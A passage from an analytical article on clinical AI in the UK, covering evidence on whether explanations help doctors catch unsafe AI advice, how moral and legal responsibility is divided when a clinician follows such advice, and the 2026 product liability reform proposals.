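The performance claim has weaker support than the diagram suggests. The network outperformed five other models, but this does not show that its predictions are timely enough to be safe. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not justify deployment and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

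### Objections to post-hoc explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. She wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. Jia and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods have this limitation, but argue that performance also matters for safety, so a less accurate interpretable model is not necessarily safer. For the ventilator model, the strength of their argument depends on the performance gap between 0.923 and 0.827.

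Another objection is that these methods describe a model's behaviour without justifying it. DeepLIFT can show that ventilator mode influenced a prediction, but not whether it should have. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to provide the trust and transparency their supporters promise for decisions about individual patients. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions regulators against requiring post-hoc explanations. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit such criticisms and defend explainable AI.

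Jia and colleagues agree that an explanation justifies nothing on its own. They reply that justification comes from clinical judgement, and that explanations give clinicians something to judge. The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit AI systems for flaws and biases, and most of the ventilator study is this kind of audit. The two sides disagree mainly about bedside use, where Jia and colleagues assume that a busy clinician can use an explanation to spot bad advice.

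### Do explanations help doctors catch bad advice?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at Imperial College London of how doctors respond to unsafe AI advice. AAIP helped to fund the study, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023). Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six simulated sepsis patients, with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

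The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it. Real errors may be harder to catch, because the researchers chose doses that most clinicians would find inappropriate.

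Each recommendation came with four explanations on the same screen:

- how much better the AI rated its chosen dose than the alternatives
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality
- the five most important features
- the three most influential training examples

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked had looked. Their fixations on the AI screen averaged 962 when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small sample. Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not match how much they looked at it. They rated the training examples lowest, at 1.4 out of 4, but looked at them more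 than at any other explanation relative to the space they took up.

Every doctor saw all four explanations every time, so the study cannot show whether doctors would have caught fewer errors without the explanations. It does suggest the doctors recognised bad advice mainly from the dose itself.

A larger risk is that doctors see the warning in an explanation and follow the advice anyway. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model. Explanations did not prevent this drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations clearly showed the biased model relying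 on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

More recent work is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, rated only eight of its included studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

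Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which was already an old model. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis.

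Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors judging the advice better, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw little more than a diagnosis did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The reasoning mostly made doctors more willing to accept correct advice, and the model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. However, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time.

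Clinicians may not learn to recognise a system's errors by using it either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. The physicians treated the patients and saw the results, but struggled to learn that the system was wrong.

Explanations may work better when a doctor can check them directly. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports that such explanations helped people check the evidence in chest X-rays. A reader can look at the part of an X-ray an explanation points to and see whether the abnormality is there. The ventilator model's feature scores are harder to check because a clinician can confirm which mode the ventilator is in but cannot see from the patient how much the mode should count.

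## Who is responsible when a clinician acts on AI advice

A doctor who cannot check how a system reached its advice may still have to answer for acting on it. In a slightly extended version of an example from Lawton and colleagues, a doctor is deciding whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin, and software that reads her electronic record recommends it. The software is less accurate for people of her ethnic background because of the data it learnt from, but the doctor doesn't know this. The doctor agrees, and the patient's blood sugar later falls so low that she collapses.

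### Four senses of responsibility

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, distinguish four senses of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- **Causal responsibility** means having helped to bring something about. The software, its developers and the doctor all helped to cause the collapse.
- **Role responsibility** covers the duties that come with a job. Developers should check their training data, and the doctor owes the patient a duty of care.
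- **Moral responsibility** means deserving praise or blame.
- **Legal responsibility** includes having to pay compensation or face punishment.

A party can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Software can cause harm, but it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. A hospital can owe compensation for a doctor's mistake even if the hospital did nothing to cause it. Ryan and colleagues also divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to people who did it voluntarily, and people are accountable for an act if others call on them to answer for it. Poor testing could be attributable to the developer even if everyone holds the doctor accountable.

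### The argument from control and understanding

The 2020 paper by Habli and colleagues addresses moral but not legal responsibility. Its first premise, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people are morally accountable for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Losing control through recklessness or being ignorant through negligence does not excuse them.

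The second premise is that clinical AI weakens the doctor's control. A doctor cannot steer the software while it produces a recommendation, or be sure that it weighs the evidence as a clinician would. For example, a doctor may ignore a very abnormal blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the software treats it as accurate. The third premise is that AI also weakens the doctor's understanding, because it is hard to see how many systems reach their recommendations.

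Habli and colleagues accept that the doctor controls and understands the final decision. But they argue that this account is incomplete, because the software has already interpreted the data, and a heavy workload or a habit of relying on the software can affect the doctor's choice. Safety engineers have similar problems, because the risk to patients is hard to measure and reduce without a full specification. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for accountability.

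The premise about understanding is the weakest. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and they use automated readings of heart traces without knowing how the program produces them. Even if a system is opaque, a doctor can learn the likely consequences of following its advice from good trial evidence. A doctor who relies on the system without such evidence may be negligently ignorant. In the insulin case, the doctor has a good excuse if the developer kept quiet about the weakness, and the developer is then harder to excuse. The argument therefore gives stronger support for extending accountability to developers than for concluding that nobody is accountable.

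### Mapping duties before an accident

AR-TAS researchers developed a way to map these duties in advance. Each entry takes the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where O is a decision, action or omission. Analysts draw the actors, their tasks and what the tasks produce, such as a dataset or a prediction. They then look for problems using prompt words such as "missing", "late", "overloaded" and "conflict".

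Ryan and colleagues applied this to a tool they were developing for people with type 2 diabetes. It rates a patient's risk of a complication, such as a heart attack within six months, as high or low. They traced one path from gaps in the training data to a misleading prediction and then to the wrong treatment. They attributed the inadequate training and testing to the developer, but expected the clinician to be held accountable for the wrong diagnosis.

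The published extract of the analysis lists seven possible failures. Developers would address two by checking the software tools and the training data. The remedies for the other five fall mostly to the clinician, who should talk to the patient, consult the explanation, follow the patient's progress and put clinical expertise first. *What's my role?* concludes that the tool may have increased the clinician's burden of risk. A hospital could consider such a finding before buying a system. The method does not yet have criteria for deciding who is morally accountable or legally liable, so analysts rely on their own judgement.

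### The insulin case in English law

Lawton and colleagues call a clinician a "liability sink" if the clinician absorbs legal liability for an AI system's faults while having little control over how it reaches its advice. The term is an analogy with a heat sink, which draws heat away from a component. In his declaration of interests, Lawton is described as "a potential liability sink". He and his colleagues compare the clinician to a Tesla driver. In many collisions, the car's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to react, yet a British court would probably find the driver liable.

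The patient who collapsed would probably bring a negligence claim. She would have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused her injury. The duty is easy to establish. Courts judge the standard by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. Under this test, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. Since the *Bolitho* case in 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis.

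If no responsible doctor would have started insulin, the software's recommendation is unlikely to excuse the doctor who did. Lawton and colleagues cite *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, in which the Court of Appeal cleared a junior doctor who had asked a senior colleague to check his work. Consulting an AI is unlikely to count in the same way, because the law currently treats AI as a product and NHS guidance leaves the final decision to the professional.

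If the claim succeeds, the hospital pays through vicarious liability, but the court must first find the doctor at fault. For a doctor employed by the NHS, the main burden is therefore more likely to be the finding of fault and its possible effect on their career than the money.

The claim could also fail. If responsible doctors would have started insulin on the same information, the doctor was not negligent. The patient would then need to claim against someone else and may bear the loss. The term "liability sink" tends to draw attention away from this possibility.

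She could turn to the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Lawton and colleagues identify several obstacles:

- Software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product.
- Courts assess the defect at the time of supply, so later updates and learning do not count.
- The patient must prove the defect and its link to her injury, which may require costly expert evidence about an opaque system.
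- The producer has a "state of the art" defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The patient could also sue the developer in negligence. A doctor who has lost a case can ask the developer to contribute to the compensation, but must show that the developer is liable too, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims. The doctor and the hospital remain the easiest to sue.

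A legal statement from July 2026 makes it look somewhat easier to hold the developer liable. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce concluded that developers of task-specific AI, which could well include the maker of an insulin tool, may often owe a duty of care. It agreed that most standalone software falls outside the 1987 Act. It also warned that professionals may be negligent if they fail to use AI when a competent colleague would have, so switching the system off will not always protect a doctor.

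### The case for holding the decision-maker responsible

There is a good case for holding the doctor responsible for the final choice, because the doctor met the patient and was free to reject the advice. Patients benefit from knowing whom to hold to account, and Habli and colleagues themselves say that accountability guards against complacency and supports trust. Doctors might also check advice less carefully if they expected the developer to share responsibility for a mistake.

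The York and Bradford researchers do not want to exempt clinicians from responsibility. In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) acknowledge that clinicians are used to taking risks. But they argue that accepting a risk requires some understanding and control, and that a doctor can keep these for every patient only by redoing much of the AI's work.

Lawton and colleagues therefore favour shared liability. They cite a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to pool the risk through insurance. Shared liability would also put pressure on developers, who are best placed to prevent harm. A developer can correct a flaw in the training data once for all patients, whereas a doctor has to catch its effects one patient at a time.

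This reply is convincing when the fault is hidden, as in the insulin case, but less so when the AI recommends a dose that any competent doctor should reject. A fair scheme would need to distinguish between these cases, and the proposals do not yet include a way to divide the cost.

Habli, Sujan and Lawton also describe a different division of work they call "decision referral". The AI would decide the cases it can handle with high certainty, without a human recheck, and clinicians would decide the rest. No clinician would then be nominally in charge of a decision the software had made.

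### Sixty-three simulated consultations

Shared CAIRE, the project that the MPS Foundation funded, tested how clinicians respond to different uses of AI. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a white paper with ten further authors, report the results. Twenty-one clinicians each held three simulated consultations, 63 in all. The decision was whether to start insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section, and actors played most of the patients. The researchers scripted the AI's output in advance and compared six models of its use:

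| Model | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: an ordinary consultation |
| 2 | Gives a recommendation for the clinician to accept or replace |
| 3 | Highlights relevant information, such as risk figures, without a recommendation |
| 4 | Gives both information and a recommendation |
| 5 | Talks to the patient and agrees a decision, which the clinician approves or rejects |
| 6 | Talks to the patient, then gives the clinician the conversation, information and a recommendation |

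Each specialty had three scenarios. The AI's advice followed clinical guidance in one and conflicted with it in another. In the third, the right treatment was unclear, but the AI presented only one option.

Clinicians generally preferred Model 3. They liked having risk figures and disliked simple answers to complicated cases, especially when the AI had not considered the patient's wishes or an earlier traumatic birth. They also wanted to know where the figures came from. Each clinician saw only three of the six models, so only about half can have tried Model 3, and the preference comes from a small group. The study measured what clinicians liked and did not follow real patients.

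Every clinician said they would be liable if a patient came to harm, though one made an exception for an AI that treated the patient with no clinician involved. In Model 5, the AI and the patient had already agreed on a decision, but every clinician chose to see the patient anyway, which would remove much of the time saved.

Lawton and colleagues warn of "algorithmic deference", in which clinicians follow an AI's recommendation against their better judgement, perhaps to avoid blame. It differs from automation bias, in which a person trusts the machine too much. One obstetrician kept second-guessing herself when the AI wrongly recommended a vaginal birth. Another doctor felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and would have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes.

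The insulin example is weaker evidence than it appears because, according to the white paper, the AI's advice matched clinical guidance, so the pressure may have pushed the doctor towards the recommended treatment. The results show that disagreeing with an AI can be uncomfortable, but they do not show how often this discomfort changes a decision or how often clinicians followed the wrong recommendations.

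A doctor's fear of rejecting AI advice may still be reasonable, since a lawyer would ask why the doctor had ignored it. The white paper cites a study in which potential jurors thought it more reasonable for doctors to accept AI advice than to reject it, even when the advice was non-standard. That study was American, but in England judges decide negligence claims against doctors without a jury. In an interview study, *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following AI advice. Two others thought AI could help them by documenting the reasons for a decision.

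### Disclosure and the reviewers' verdicts

In 41 of 53 simulations (77%), the patient actor said the clinician had not mentioned the AI. The white paper gives "disclosure" rates of 28 out of 35 for diabetes and 13 out of 18 for obstetrics, but these add up to the 41 cases of non-disclosure, so clinicians mentioned the AI in only 7 of 35 diabetes consultations (20%) and 5 of 18 obstetric ones (28%).

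The overall rate of non-disclosure may also be slightly too high. Model 5 had no patient actor, and removing its roughly ten consultations from the 63 leaves about 53. That total therefore seems to include the Model 1 consultations, where there was no AI to mention. Without them, the rate would be about 72%.

Most actors did not mind, though some wanted to know about the AI for major decisions. Lawton and colleagues recommend letting clinicians decide whether to tell patients, with guidance on critical cases in which patients should always know. One of their reasons is that hearing about a disagreement with the AI could undermine a patient's confidence. But a patient might reasonably want to know about such a disagreement, and because the actors faced no real risk, their reactions are poor evidence of how patients would feel.

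Other clinicians then read transcripts of the consultations, as a rough imitation of the Bolam test. The white paper gives the number of reviewers as both 28 and 27, but 27 fits better because each reviewer read three transcripts and there were 81 reviews. Reviewers rated 10% of the consultations below expectations. They agreed with the outcome in 73% of cases and thought colleagues would agree in 81%.

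These percentages don't translate directly into legal results. A doctor can pass the Bolam test with the support of a responsible minority, so a reviewer's disagreement doesn't imply negligence. The white paper also combines the verdicts for all six models, so readers can't tell whether the AI made decisions easier or harder to defend. Reviewers were also asked who would be responsible if the patient came to harm. The clinicians in the study had been unanimous, but reviewers named the clinician in only 30 of 67 answers (45%), and some named the hospital or said that it would depend on the circumstances.

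The consultation results come from the white paper. The team's peer-reviewed conference paper from 2024 describes how it developed the prototypes.

### Information only, until the law changes

The white paper's first recommendation is that AI tools should give clinicians information but not recommendations. The second is that hospitals should wait for product liability reform before deploying systems that make recommendations. Lawton and colleagues want to protect doctors from pressure to accept advice they consider defensible but not best for the patient.

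The legal problem would remain even if the AI stopped making recommendations. A wrong risk figure can mislead a doctor as easily as wrong advice, and the 1987 Act excludes standalone software in both cases. In their 2024 paper, Lawton and colleagues concede that alternative models may not remove the clinician's liability, but argue that doctors would accept that liability more readily if they understood the decision and had real control over it.

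Doctors can also feel pressured by information alone. One doctor described feeling guilty and exposed after disagreeing with the AI, in a consultation that the white paper labels as Model 3. Unless the label is wrong, the doctor treated the information as a recommendation. If a tool reports a high risk from vaginal birth, the doctor can easily infer a recommendation against it. The white paper addresses part of this problem by warning hospitals against linking a diagnostic tool to a protocol that dictates the treatment.

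The first recommendation is a reasonable precaution while evidence on treatment recommendations is thin, but the study cannot show that it would make patients safer. If a system had good evidence of benefit, withholding its recommendations until Parliament changed the law could harm patients. The white paper also suggests a quicker solution, in which a hospital could buy a system that makes recommendations if the supplier agreed by contract to cover or share the cost of harm from following them.

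### Reform in late 2026

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. According to its *Product liability* page, its provisional proposals would count software and AI systems as products however the supplier delivers them. They would also let a court presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, unless the producer disproved it.

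Under these changes, the patient in the insulin case could claim against the developer without proving fault, and might not have to prove the defect herself. The commission would keep the existing defences, updated for digital products, so the developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw at the time. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on it.

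The European Union is further ahead. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, came into force on 8 December 2024. According to the law firm CMS, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Because of Brexit, it will not change the British regime.

Separately, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities, and wants contracts to set out who controls which risks. It also wants the health department to ensure that patients can obtain redress after substandard care.

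Medical Protection, whose foundation paid for Shared CAIRE, welcomed the commission's recognition of the liability-sink problem. Its deputy medical director said in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that it was disappointing that the report made no specific recommendations on product liability law. The government has said it will respond to the commission separately. In the meantime, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has published guidance on how its indemnity schemes apply to AI.
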